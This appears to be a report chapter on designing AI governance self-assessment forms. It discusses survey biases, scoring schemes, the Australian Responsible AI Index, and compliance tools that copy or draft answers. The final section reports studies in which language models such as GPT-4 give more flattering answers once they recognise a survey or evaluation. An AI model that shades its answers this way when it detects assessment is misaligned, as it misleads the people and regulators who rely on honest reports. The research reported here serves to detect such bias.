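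For a governance form, four answers other than "yes", "no" and "partly" are worth separating, because each calls for a different response:

| Answer | What it means | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Don't know | The respondent lacks the answer, but someone else may have it | Ask that person |
| Not yet checked | Nobody in the organisation has found out | Set a date for the check |
| Not applicable | The control would serve no purpose for this system | Give the reason |
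| Cannot disclose | The respondent knows but may not say | Provide a confidential way to answer |

A "not yet checked" answer would have improved two of the Dutch results. The organisation that entered placeholder risk classes could have said that it had not classified those systems, and a ministry that had not looked for banned AI could have said so instead of reporting none. A careless ministry could still report none, but it would then be falsely stating that it had checked.

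"Not applicable" needs the most care, because it can raise a score even when no one claims a control that does not exist. If a form asks about 20 controls and reports the share in place, an organisation with 12 controls, four gaps and four unknowns scores 12 out of 20, or 60%. If the respondent marks the four unknowns as "not applicable" and the form leaves them out of the total, the score rises to 12 out of 16, or 75%. A designer can limit this by tying the answer to a verifiable fact, such as "the system does not process personal data".

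Companies have some good reasons to answer "cannot disclose". A developer may not want to publish how it detects misuse, since the people misusing its system can read the report. A contract with a supplier may forbid the developer to share test results. These reasons usually justify withholding the details of a control but seldom whether it exists, so the answer deserves some suspicion on a yes-or-no question. A regulator that can receive confidential information has little need to offer this option.

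Four options also take longer to read than fewer would, and a respondent in a hurry may choose carelessly. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people who fill in AI governance forms use such options correctly. A designer could easily check by asking a few dozen respondents to explain their choices.

### Asking who would know

Interviewers have traditionally followed a "don't know" with a prompt such as "take your time" or "what is your best guess?" (Bolcic-Jankovic, Campbell and colleagues, 2021, *Using 'Don't Know' Responses in a Survey of Oncologists Regarding Medicinal Cannabis*). In the British experiment, the best-guess prompt produced answers no better than chance.

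Online forms can prompt automatically. Ghassim (2025), in *The Effects of Interactive Requests*, tested a pop-up in the same ten-country survey that appeared when someone tried to move on without answering. It reduced missing answers by about a fifth on four of six questions. The share of correct answers did not change on the one factual question, which asked where the International Monetary Fund has its headquarters. This is weak evidence that answer quality held up, because the pop-up had little effect on how many people answered that question, so any change in accuracy would have been hard to detect.

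Prompts like these ask the same person to try again, but a governance form can ask "who would know?", which is useful even if the respondent has nothing to add. If she names the analyst, the form can go to the analyst. If she names the supplier, the organisation learns that it depends on the supplier for the answer and can check whether its contract gives it a right to ask. If she cannot name anyone, the answer should probably change to "not yet checked". An auditor can also start with whoever she names.

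A short follow-up question after "don't know" makes that answer slower to give than "yes". Ghassim notes that some people respond to prompts because answering is quicker than skipping. On a governance form, the quicker answer would often be a false yes. Asking an equally short question after "yes", such as "how do you know?", would make the two answers take about the same time.

A "don't know" answer also needs a date by which someone must resolve it. Canada requires a second assessment before production, which is an obvious deadline. "Don't know" is a reasonable answer about monitoring while a team is still designing a system, but a department that gives the same answer the week before launch should have to explain why it is going ahead.

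## Do yes–no and agree–disagree questions inflate the score?

Some respondents will say "yes" because of the wording of the question, even when "don't know" is an option. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, the tendency to say "yes" or "agree" whatever the statement says. It usually moves a survey result by a few percentage points and occasionally by twenty or so. On a governance form it nearly always raises the score, because "yes" nearly always describes the better-governed organisation.

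### Why people say yes

Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, list three explanations for why people tend to agree with statements, each with some evidence behind it. Some people are polite by temperament and prefer to avoid friction. Others assume the researcher believes the statement, and defer to someone they think knows better. Others make little effort. People tend to test a claim by searching their memory for cases that confirm it, and a respondent taking shortcuts stops at the first one.

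Memory search is probably the most important of these for governance forms. Suppose the insurer's compliance manager is asked whether her company monitors its AI systems after launch. She remembers a fraud model that someone reviewed in May and says yes. If the question had been whether any system goes unmonitored, she might have remembered a neglected chatbot and said yes just as honestly.

Deference may also matter, even without an interviewer. A regulator who asks "Do you have a process for monitoring deployed AI?" implies that a well-run company should have one. Politeness seems less relevant to someone filling in an online form at work, but some respondents now use language models to draft answers, and these models also tend to agree.

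### How large the effect is

The usual test is to give one random group a statement and another group its opposite. In experiments published in 1981, Schuman and Presser asked one group of Americans whether individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. About 57% of the other group agreed that social conditions were more to blame. So at least one in six people must have been ready to agree with either statement.

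Krosnick and Presser reviewed this literature in 2010 and estimated that the tendency to agree has an average effect of about ten percentage points. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, while 42% disagreed with its opposite. In seven studies that asked the same people about both versions, 22% agreed with both and 10% disagreed with both.

Much of this evidence concerns opinions, but the effect also appears when people answer questions of fact. For *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected 2025), Hill and Roberts asked people in the United States and China 53 questions about rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts, randomly using either the original wording or a negated one. On all but one question, more people endorsed the claim when that meant agreeing with the statement than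 when it meant disagreeing. For example, 64% accepted the true statement that the FBI director had told Congress about new Clinton emails shortly before the 2016 election, but only 22% rejected a statement denying it. Paying people for correct answers did not solve the problem. The correction changed one result, and Hill and Roberts stood by the rest.

Hill and Roberts had reported that less educated people acquiesced more, as older studies had found. This result needed correcting because the survey company had coded 14 missing answers about education as −3105. Without those 14 people, the pattern reversed. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) then repeated the experiment twice in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*. On the original survey platform, people who reported a postgraduate degree again seemed to acquiesce most. This pattern probably came from careless or dishonest respondents,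 because it did not appear on a better panel where the researchers could check what people said about their education. The average gap between the two wordings was also smaller on the better panel, about 5 points compared with 12.

If acquiescence raises the result under one wording as much as it lowers it under the other, the true figure lies midway, and each wording is wrong by half the gap between them. That error is about 5 points for the studies that Krosnick and Presser reviewed and 2.5 for the better panel, but 21 for the question about the FBI. People filling in governance forms are probably more careful than the average online volunteer, but they are often asked about things they only half know, and the effect seems to be largest for half-known facts like the FBI letter.

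### What acquiescence does to a maturity score

Suppose a form lists 20 controls, and a respondent says "yes" without thinking on one question in ten and answers the rest correctly. An organisation with 16 controls will on average report 16.4, because only four of its answers could become a false yes. One with four controls will report 5.6. Weak organisations gain the most, so the form makes them look more like strong ones. Unlike the random slips described earlier, which could also lower a score, acquiescence on a form like this can only raise it.

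Acquiescence can also make unrelated things appear related. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports 160 tests on political and psychological scales, in which acquiescence could badly distort the strength of a relationship and sometimes reverse its direction. A survey that asks the same executives whether they have AI controls and whether their AI projects have paid off is open to this error. Executives who agree readily will say yes to both, and the controls will appear to help even if they do nothing.

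### Questions that name the answer

One remedy is to replace "agree" and "disagree" with options that describe the thing being measured. Researchers call questions with such options item-specific or construct-specific. For example, a survey can ask people to rate their health from excellent to bad instead of asking whether they agree that it is excellent. Respondents then no longer have to convert their view into a degree of agreement. This also removes an ambiguity, because a manager who disagrees that "our monitoring is good" may think it is either poor or excellent.

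Saris and colleagues compared agree–disagree questions with item-specific ones in the European Social Survey, which interviews large random samples in many countries. Respondents answered questions on the same topics in both formats, about an hour apart. The researchers then estimated each question's quality, meaning the share of the variation in answers that reflects people's actual views rather than random error or the format. On immigration, averaged over 23 countries, the item-specific questions scored between 0.85 and 0.89 and the five-point agree–disagree versions between 0.48 and 0.51. The item-specific questions still scored about 0.76 when another group answered them late in the survey, where the agree–disagree versions had been.

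The two versions were not quite equivalent, which may explain part of the gap. One asked whether the country should allow many, some, a few or no immigrants, and the other asked whether it should allow more. But item-specific questions also did better on most other topics, and the agree–disagree scale did worse with seven or eleven points.

Item-specific questions did not do better on a question about how often doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. The item-specific version scored 0.21, while one of the agree–disagree versions scored 0.48. The researchers attributed this to patients not knowing what doctors withhold. A better question format can't give respondents knowledge they lack, so a governance form with item-specific questions still needs a "don't know" option.

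Other studies have found that item-specific questions have a smaller advantage or none. *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) compared the two formats in the 2012 American National Election Study, using questions about whether people feel they can influence politics. The item-specific questions were no more reliable or valid, even among the respondents most likely to acquiesce. *Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers* (Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned 64 people to one of the two formats. The agree–disagree scale was more reliable and neither was more valid, though people seemed to think harder about the item-specific questions.

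A 2022 review by Dykema and colleagues in *Research in Social and Administrative Pharmacy* found three studies in which item-specific questions were more valid, none in which agree–disagree questions were more valid, and six with no consistent difference. On reliability, five studies favoured item-specific questions, two favoured agree–disagree questions and two found no difference. The reliability results are harder to interpret, because someone who agrees with everything gives very consistent answers. The review cites an experiment by Kuru and Pasek on Facebook use in which the agree–disagree questions looked less reliable after the researchers adjusted for the effect of the format, while the item-specific questions did not.

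The evidence for item-specific questions is good but not overwhelming, and almost all of it comes from questions about attitudes. Another reason to prefer them on governance forms is that an auditor can check a specific answer.

### Reversing half the questions

Another remedy is a balanced scale, in which "yes" is the good answer to half the questions and the bad answer to the other half. This works well for groups. Suppose a ministry asks 200 organisations "Has someone reviewed every deployed AI system in the past year?" and another 200 "Has any deployed AI system gone without a review in the past year?" If 70% of the first group say yes and 50% of the second say no, the midpoint is 60%, which is correct if acquiescence is equally strong for both wordings. Hill and Roberts make the same assumption in a similar correction but could not test it.

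Reversing half the questions can correct the average score but leave individual scores wrong. For example, two organisations might answer "yes" to everything on a form with ten questions, five of them reversed. One organisation has nine of the ten controls and the other has one. Both score five, because "yes" earns a point on each normal question and nothing on the reversed ones. Their average of five is right, but one score is four points too low and the other is four points too high. Without the reversed questions, both would have scored ten.

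Even the average was right only because the two organisations had an average of five controls. If they had nine and five, the true average would be seven, but the form would still give five. This is why Saris and colleagues object to balancing. It puts people who agree with everything near the middle of the scale, and there is no reason to think they belong there.

Balancing works better for a respondent who reads each question but leans towards "yes", because the lean adds about as much to the score on one half of the form as it takes away on the other. *Controlling Acquiescence Bias with Multidimensional IRT Modeling* describes statistical models that estimate this lean for each person and can, under certain assumptions, produce corrected individual scores. An official using a corrected score to decide whether a system may go live would have to trust those assumptions.

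Reversed questions may also be harder to answer. In the questions about doctors, answers to statements with "rarely" were about half the quality of answers to statements with "usually". But in *True or False* (Primi, 2019), 12,987 Brazilian students answered scales on social and emotional skills with half the items reversed, and the reversed items were more valid. A designer can at least avoid "not", since answering "no" to "we do not review our systems" is confusing.

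Reversed questions on a governance form may be most useful for finding answers that need checking. If an organisation says that someone reviewed every system last year, and also that some systems went without a review, at least one answer is false, and a regulator can phone to ask which. This won't catch respondents who are deliberately making their organisation look good, since they will answer "no" to the reversed question.

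### Checklists or a yes or no for each item

Many forms, including the Hiroshima one, ask respondents to tick everything that applies. The alternative, called forced choice, requires a "yes" or "no" for each item. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006) ran 16 comparisons in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* and found that people endorse more items when they have to answer each one.

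The extra "yes" answers from forced-choice questions could be true ones that a checklist misses or false ones that acquiescence adds. Pew Research Center tested both formats on 4,581 American adults in 2018 and concluded, in *When Online Survey Respondents Only 'Select Some That Apply'*, that forced choice was more accurate. Its explanation was that checklists take discipline, and people without enough motivation leave out items that apply to them. Pew now uses forced choice in its online surveys whenever it can.

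MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats*, an analysis by a research consultancy, lists gaps between the formats from 0.05 to 24 percentage points, with 7.3 for Pew. The smallest came from studies that put all the yes–no items in a single grid, and the largest from studies that asked them one at a time. The consultancy thinks it is too early for everyone to switch from select-all to yes–no questions, especially in research on how people use products.

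Pew's conclusion may not carry over fully to governance. Most people know whether something has happened to them, so an extra "yes" in a general survey is often a true answer they would otherwise have skipped. A compliance manager may not know whether a control exists, and she has a reason not to skip boxes that make her company look good, so more of her extra "yes" answers are likely to be false. Forced choice still has a clear advantage because it leaves no ambiguous empty boxes. The safest format is probably to ask about each item separately, offer "don't know", and ask for some detail after every "yes".

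### Rewriting one question

The statement "We monitor deployed AI systems effectively", with five options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", has nearly every fault described so far. A designer could replace it with four questions:

- Which AI systems were in use on 30 June?
- For which of them did someone compare a sample of the system's decisions with the correct outcomes between 1 January and 30 June?
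- On what date did the most recent comparison for each system take place?
- Who carried it out, and does that person belong to the team that runs the system?

Dropping "agree" removes the easy default answer. On its own this would achieve little, because managers would still have to grade themselves to answer "How effective is your monitoring?", and the factory managers in the World Management Survey did that badly. Dropping "effectively" as well removes the need for managers to grade themselves.

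If the question describes an activity instead of using the word "monitor", companies can't interpret the word in different ways. A company whose only monitoring is an alert when a server goes down can no longer honestly answer "yes".

Asking which systems are monitored, and therefore how many, makes it harder for a single example to justify a "yes". A manager who remembers one review of a fraud model can agree that "we monitor our systems", but here that review counts as only one system out of nine. The manager also doesn't have to decide how many monitored systems are enough for a "yes". If the insurer checks three of its nine systems, the manager reports three. The list of systems matters as much as the count, because an organisation that forgets its six unreviewed systems would report three out of three.

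The dates rule out plans and lapsed routines. A manager who remembers only the approved monitoring plan would have no comparison after March to enter. The dates also show whether a company reviews its systems regularly or reviewed them all in the week before the form was due.

If a manager has to name the person who did the work, she usually checks with that person before answering, and an auditor knows whom to contact. The answer also shows whether the people who run a system are the only ones checking it.

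These questions take longer to answer and will produce more "don't know" answers than the original. They also don't cover whether the comparisons were any good, so an auditor would still have to read a few. A respondent could invent a date, but a false date is much easier to disprove than an overconfident "strongly agree".

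## How far do respondents make their organisation look good?

Some respondents give a flattering answer instead of an accurate one, however well the question is worded. This is called social desirability bias. In surveys of individuals, it usually shifts results by less than ten percentage points, though it has shifted some by more than twenty. Nobody seems to have measured it for AI governance forms. The nearest evidence is an Australian survey that compares organisations' confidence with the practices they report, and this evidence is weaker than it first appears.

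### Deceiving others and deceiving oneself

*Pouring water into wine*, a paper on survey methods, summarises how the psychologist Delroy Paulhus divides the bias into two parts. Impression management means misleading other people. Self-deception is largely unconscious and protects a person's good opinion of themselves.

The compliance manager who knows that all nine monthly checks have lapsed but still ticks the monitoring box is managing impressions. Her director may be deceiving himself. He approved the monitoring plan, thinks of the insurer as a careful company, and would sincerely rate its monitoring at eight out of ten without asking whether the checks still happen. A promise of confidentiality might persuade the manager to answer truthfully, but it would not change the director's answer. He also lacks information, so his case overlaps with ignorance, but his error leans towards the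 answer he prefers.

In *Sensitive questions in surveys* (2007), Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan reviewed research on topics such as drug use and abortion. They found that misreporting was quite common and depended largely on the situation, especially whether people had something embarrassing to report and how the survey was designed. Respondents edited their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble from third parties. Yan's later slides, *Asking Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (2016), add that this editing is sometimes automatic, so the line between Paulhus's two categories is not sharp.

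Yan also distinguishes questions that are sensitive for everyone, such as income, from questions that are sensitive only for people with a particular answer, such as marijuana use. Most governance questions are of the second kind. An insurer that monitors its systems loses nothing by saying so, so false answers should come mainly from organisations with weak oversight.

People report more sensitive behaviour when there is no interviewer. In one comparison that Yan lists, 1.81 times as many people reported having used cocaine when they answered on a computer as when they answered face to face. For smoking, the ratio between text messages and phone interviews was only 1.08. Governance forms already have no interviewer, so any pressure to make the organisation look good might come from the people who read the form afterwards.

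Another remedy is a forgiving introduction, such as "Many organisations have not yet set up monitoring". In the experiments Yan cites, introductions like this raised admissions of academic cheating by between 31% and 68%, but lowered admissions of drink-driving in two of three studies. A designer would have to test such an introduction before relying on it.

### How large the bias usually is

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that sensitivity bias arises only when four conditions hold. The respondent has some person or organisation in mind, believes that party can work out the answer, believes that party prefers a particular answer, and expects embarrassment, a fine or some worse consequence for not giving it.

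All four conditions hold for a Canadian department, because its Algorithmic Impact Assessment is public and can lead to stricter requirements. If the same officials answered an anonymous academic survey, the second condition would mostly not hold. Researchers who use anonymous surveys will therefore probably find less overstatement than published forms contain.

To estimate the size of the bias, Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with list experiments, which hide each person's answer inside a total. One random group sees four harmless statements and reports only how many apply to them. Another group sees the same four plus the sensitive one. If the first group averages 1.7 and the second 2.0, the sensitive statement applies to about 30% of people. The gap between that figure and the direct answers is the estimated bias. Blair and colleagues analysed 264 of these comparisons, grouped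 by the direction in which researchers expected people to shade the truth:

| Topic | Expected distortion | Average bias, in points | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Over-reporting | +14 | 21 |
| Voting in an election | Over-reporting | +7 | 10 |
| Selling one's vote | Under-reporting | −8 | 19 |
| All topics | Over-reporting | +12 | 68 |
| All topics | Under-reporting | −4 | 196 |

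A false yes on a governance form is over-reporting, so +12 points is the most relevant average. It is only a rough guide, because Blair and colleagues estimate that the true bias in a new study of this kind could be anywhere from −13 to +36 points. Almost a third of the 68 studies concern authoritarian regimes, where the wrong answer can lead to prison, and none of the 68 asked people to answer for an employer.

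A 12-point gap between reported and actual adoption can also reflect a high rate of false answers. Suppose 40 of 100 organisations have a control and 52 report it. If nobody who has the control denies it, then 12 of the 60 organisations without it, or one in five, gave a false yes. If only ten organisations had the control, the same rate would lead 18 of the other 90 to claim it. Nearly two-thirds of the 28 reports would then be false, so a regulator should be most suspicious of a "yes" when the control is rare.

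The main weakness of the meta-analysis is that Blair and colleagues did not know the true answers for most topics, but researchers in Mississippi could check survey answers against a real vote. In November 2011 the state's voters rejected an anti-abortion amendment by 57.6% to 42.4%, although a poll the day before had found only 44% of likely voters opposed. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro phoned people listed in state records as having voted and compared their answers with the official county results. Direct questions understated the "no" vote by more than 20 points in most counties.

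Rosenfeld and colleagues picked 19 counties where they expected people to hide their vote, so 20 points is closer to a bad case than a typical one. But they found that a list experiment removed only part of the bias. Blair and colleagues used list experiments as their benchmark, so their average estimates of bias may be too low.

### Randomised response

Rosenfeld and colleagues got better results from randomised response, a method Stanley Warner introduced in 1965 that uses chance to protect respondents' privacy.

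Suppose a regulator asks 600 organisations whether they have put an AI system into use that nobody monitors. Each respondent rolls a die and keeps the result secret. Anyone who rolls a one must say "yes", anyone who rolls a six must say "no", and everyone else answers truthfully. On average, 100 organisations say "yes" because of the die, 100 say "no" because of the die, and 400 answer the question. If 240 organisations, or 40%, say "yes", about 100 of those answers came from the die. That leaves 140 honest "yes" answers out of 400, which is 35%. In general,

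observed share of "yes" = 1/6 + 2/3 × true share

so the true share is (0.40 − 1/6) ÷ 2/3 = 0.35.

The calculation works for a group because the number of people who roll a one is predictable. It cannot score one organisation, because only the respondent knows what they rolled. In this example, a "yes" raises the probability that an organisation has an unmonitored system from 35% to 73%, and a "no" lowers it to 10%. If the regulator acted on every "yes", more than a quarter of the organisations it pursued would have no unmonitored system. That uncertainty is also why the method works, since respondents would have no reason to be honest if the regulator could tell which organisations had one.

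Asking one organisation many such questions does not solve the problem. With 20 questions and a new roll for each, the organisation's estimated score would have a margin of error of about 25 points either way. More questions would narrow the margin, but the regulator would also learn more about the organisation, and respondents would notice.

Even to produce an estimate for a whole sector, the method needs a large sample. With a random sample of 600, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 4 for a direct question. With 60 organisations it is 19 points, which is too wide for most purposes. List experiments are even less precise. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment would need 28,000 respondents to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000.

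Respondents also have to follow the rules. A compliance manager who monitors every system may refuse to write "yes" when she rolls a one. If half of the 100 organisations that roll a one say "no" instead, the estimate falls from 35% to 22.5%.

*Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) combined six studies in which researchers knew the truth about each person. Respondents gave false answers 38% of the time under randomised response and 49% of the time under ordinary methods. Face-to-face interviews did better than randomised response in two of the five studies that compared them directly. Randomised response therefore reduces the bias on average, but many people still give false answers.

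A regulator could use randomised response to estimate how much a sector overstates. If 20% of organisations admit to an unmonitored system on the official form, and a randomised response survey of the same sector gives 35%, about 15 organisations in 100 are hiding one. The survey would not correct for self-deception or ignorance, because keeping answers private doesn't help when respondents are themselves mistaken.

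### How the Australian index scores plans

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) is one of the few sources with figures on both how good organisations think their AI governance is and which controls they say they have. It surveyed 418 people who make decisions about AI in organisations with at least 20 employees, using an online business panel. The average score was 43 out of 100.

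The score covers 45 practices. An organisation gets two points for a practice it has implemented, one point for a practice it plans, and none otherwise. Fifth Quadrant groups the practices into five dimensions and rescales each dimension's score to a maximum of 20 points.

An organisation that plans all 45 practices but has implemented none therefore scores 50. That puts it in the "Implementing" band (50 to 69), which Fifth Quadrant describes as "actively implementing responsible AI with solid frameworks". An organisation that has implemented 20 practices, spread evenly across the dimensions, and plans no others scores about 44, in the lower "Developing" band.

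The rescaling also produces odd scores because the dimensions contain different numbers of practices. Implementing one of the 13 practices in accountability and oversight adds about 1.5 points, while only planning one of the six in explainability and contestability adds about 1.7.

Few organisations are likely to have only plans, but plans still make up a good part of the average score. Fifth Quadrant's figures for each band imply that organisations have implemented an average of about 14 of the 45 practices, or 32%. The average score is 43, so roughly a quarter of it comes from plans. The share is higher for some controls. In Fifth Quadrant's results from the online self-assessment tool, which uses the same index, 20% of organisations have processes to detect problems such as model drift in live systems, and 34% plan to introduce monitoring for drift. Plans would supply nearly half of the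 points for that control.

Giving credit for plans makes sense if the aim is to encourage organisations. It also lets respondents make their organisation look better than it is, since a plan is easy to report and an auditor would struggle to prove that nobody intended to carry it out.

### The gap between confidence and practice

Fifth Quadrant also asked the 418 respondents to rate their organisation's performance in several areas from 0 to 10. For human oversight, 58% gave a rating of eight or more, but only 23% said they had implemented specific oversight and control measures. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) calls this gap between confidence and implementation the most significant discovery of the year. Fifth Quadrant's announcement of the index (2025) describes the 23% as having "fully implemented" human oversight.

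The 23% figure is narrower than that sentence suggests, because the full item covers measures that "reflect the self-learning or autonomous nature of the AI system". An organisation that uses only a simple scoring model could reasonably report having none. Another item covered mechanisms that let humans intervene in critical AI decisions, which 37% had implemented. This item is closer to what the 58% rated, which was how well their organisation had integrated mechanisms for human control or intervention. Using it reduces the gap from 35 points to 21.

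It could be smaller still. If no organisation were in both the 23% and the 37%, 60% would have at least one of the two practices, slightly more than the share that was confident. If the 37% included all of the 23%, only 37% would have at least one. Some overlap is likely, but the published totals do not show how much.

The other gaps also depend on which practice is compared with confidence. For contestability, 57% were confident that they explain AI decisions clearly and let people contest them. Fifth Quadrant compared this with the 30% that had recourse mechanisms for people harmed by a system, a gap of 27 points. Comparing it with the 42% that had developed materials to explain decisions gives a gap of 15 points. For record-keeping, 52% were confident and 49% had comprehensive documentation, a gap of 3 points.

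Two questions that Fifth Quadrant did not compare give better evidence of overstatement. About 80% of respondents agreed that "we have a timely process in place" for people to challenge their AI systems, but when asked which practices they had implemented, 36% reported a formal process for challenging AI decisions. So at least about 44% agreed with the first statement without reporting the second. Some may have an informal process, such as an email address for complaints. Others probably agreed because the statement sounded right, as the agree–disagree format encourages acquiescence. Social desirability would also encourage agreement, and the survey cannot separate the two effects.

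Respondents also rated their organisation's capability to design and build a responsible AI system, at 7.4 out of 10 on average. Even the lowest band, with an average index score of 16, rated itself above 6. Unlike the factory managers' ratings, these rose with the index score. But the same person gave the rating and the answers behind the score, so anyone inclined to flatter the organisation would raise both.

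The online tool's results, published in 2026, seem to show the opposite. The organisations that used it scored 44 on average and rated their own ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10. Fifth Quadrant concluded that "they are not overstating their progress".

This conclusion depends on treating 5.9 out of 10 as close to 44 out of 100. On a 100-point scale, the rating is 59, still 15 points above the score. The gap has halved from 31 points in 2025, but neither gap measures overstatement, because nobody defined what a six means and an organisation may be capable of practices that it has not adopted. The question also changed, from respondents' capability to design and build a responsible system in 2025 to their ability to use AI responsibly in 2026.

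The samples differ even more. Fifth Quadrant recruited the 2025 respondents through a panel, whereas the organisations that used the tool chose to assess themselves, probably because they wanted its advice, which gives them less reason to exaggerate. Fifth Quadrant took the similar averages as a sign that 44 is a fair reading of the national picture, but the details do not match:

| | 2025 panel | 2026 online tool |
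|---|---|---|
| Average index score | 43 | 44 |
| Organisations in the lowest band | 17% | 31% |
| Organisations in the highest band | 12% | 21% |
| Engaged business leadership on responsible AI | 28% | 53% |
| Set up an AI risk or governance committee | 33% | 45% |
| Reviewed training data and algorithms for bias | 41% | 32% |
| Have oversight measures for self-learning or autonomous systems | 23% | 17% |

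Results for single practices differ by up to 25 points, so the near-identical averages look more like a coincidence than a confirmation. Self-ratings fell from 7.4 to 5.9, which could reflect more modest organisations, a different question or a real change in attitudes.

A deeper problem is that both comparisons set one self-report against another. Nobody checked whether the 37% of organisations that reported mechanisms for human intervention had them. A gap between confidence and reported practice shows that an organisation's answers are inconsistent, but the absence of a gap does not show that they are true. A respondent who rates the company ten out of ten and claims all 45 practices would show no gap. Some American defence contractors have reported false cybersecurity scores to the government, and a second questionnaire to the same companies would probably have produced answers that matched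 the false scores.

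## What changes when AI helps fill in the form?

Some compliance software now copies a company's answer to one question into similar questions on its other forms, so the answers match. Some products also use a language model to draft answers, and one industry body uses a model to grade them. These tools save a lot of work for companies that face several overlapping questionnaires. Nobody seems to have measured whether they make answers more or less accurate, so the evidence comes from the design of the software and from tests of language models on related tasks.

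### One answer, many claims

Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *The Amplifier Effect*, examined two EU-funded platforms that they work on, CYBERFORT and CYBER-BRIDGE. Both help small and medium-sized firms comply with European cybersecurity rules. A firm often has to deal with several frameworks, meaning laws or standards that each come with their own questions. When a user saves an answer, the software takes three steps:

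1. It finds every question with a link to the first one, including indirect links. If question A has a link to B, and B has one to C, all three form a group.
2. It writes the same answer ("yes", "no", "partial" or "not applicable") onto every question in the group, in all of the firm's open assessments.
3. It copies the user's evidence, such as a test report, onto each of those answers.

People wrote some of the links and a language model suggested others. Each time a user accepts a suggested link, the group of linked questions grows and the next answer is copied to more of them. The screen shows which other assessments share a question, but the user does not review the copied answers one by one. CYBER-BRIDGE also has an AI assistant that finds the questions most similar to the one on screen, drafts answers to all of them and lets the user accept them all at once.

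Kekatos and colleagues estimate the number of claims that rest on one answer as

1 + k(F − 1)

where *F* is the number of frameworks and *k* is the average number of links from a question to questions in other frameworks. They put *k* between two and five. With four frameworks and three links per question, one answer supports 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 claims. They call this an upper bound, but it can be too low, because the software also follows indirect links. Twenty questions in a single chain have about two links each, so with four frameworks the formula gives about seven, yet one answer would reach all 20.

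In their worked example, a firm says "yes" when asked whether its risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities, and attaches a report from a software vulnerability scanner. The platform copies both to three other questions, the last of which asks whether the firm's products go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities. If the scan covered only one of the product's three components, all four answers rest on the same incomplete evidence.

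The copying could create a false yes even if the scan were complete and the user made no mistake. Each question resembles the next, but the first and last are about different things. A firm can record a vulnerability in its risk assessment and ship the product anyway, so the first answer could be true and the last one false.

Copying also stops errors from offsetting each other. Suppose a firm must answer 100 questions and gets one decision in ten wrong. If it decides each answer separately, about ten will be wrong, and the chance of 20 or more wrong answers is about 1 in 500. If the software sorts the questions into ten groups of ten and copies one answer across each group, the average is still ten wrong, but the chance of 20 or more rises to 26%. The wrong answers will also be consistent with each other, so a regulator who compares the firm's forms will find no contradiction.

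On the other hand, a person making ten decisions may take more care over each than a person making 100. Copying could reduce total errors if it prevents enough satisficing, but only data on real users would show whether it does. Kekatos and colleagues assessed designs and did not measure user behavior. They propose using records from CYBERFORT's 43 client firms to check how long users spend on each answer and how many claims share the same document, but have not yet done so.

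They also rated how exposed 13 compliance products are to this problem, and gave their own two platforms the worst ratings. They rated the 11 commercial products from public information, without trying the software. The large commercial suites did better partly because they collect readings directly from a company's computer systems, and these readings can contradict a false answer. The readings work well for technical controls but poorly for organisational ones such as training and governance, so they would offer less protection on an AI governance form. The Hiroshima form, the Australian self-assessment and the EU's AI Act all cover monitoring after launch, so software that linked them could copy the insurer's mistaken tick onto all three.

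### Links suggested by a model

Whether an AI-suggested link does harm depends on whether the model can tell similar questions apart. Voicu (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had a language model classify 20 controls for AI systems by the role each plays in managing risk. The model's classifications agreed closely with a human expert's, scoring 0.847 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

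The model did much worse on harder tests. Voicu gave it eight pairs of control descriptions that used nearly the same words, though one control assessed a threat and the other resisted it. It told only three of the pairs apart. Rewording a description without changing its meaning changed the classification about one time in five. The first and last questions in the vulnerability example also differ in whether they concern assessing a threat or resisting it, so a similar model might well have suggested linking them. The test was small, and sorting controls into categories is not quite the same task as linking questions. But a firm that checked only the overall agreement would have thought the model was reliable.

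### Do models flatter the company?

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), one of the earliest experiments on language models as survey respondents, tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families, which their makers have since replaced. Each model answered 2,578 pairs of questions. Some pairs differed in ways known to change people's answers, such as wording that invites agreement. Others differed only by typos, which people ignore. No model followed the human pattern on all five biases, and typos changed the answers of every model. Advice on wording questions that comes from research on people may therefore not work when a model drafts the answers.

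Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire. When GPT-4 got 20 questions at once instead of one at a time, its answers moved towards the desirable end of a five-point scale by an average of 0.82 points, a very large shift equal to 1.2 standard deviations among people. After only five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could recognize a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 what the survey was had a similar effect to showing it five questions. Rewording the items to mean the opposite roughly halved the shift, so a tendency to agree with statements cannot explain all of it.

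A model can recognise a governance form at least as easily as an evaluation. Anyone who buys drafting software could therefore run a simple test by submitting the same questions one at a time and then all together, and checking whether the answers become more favourable. The personality results may not carry over, though, because a model has no true level of conscientiousness to report, whereas company documents usually limit what it can plausibly write in a governance answer. *The Personality Trap* (2026) still lists flattering answers as a concern when researchers give models personality questionnaires.

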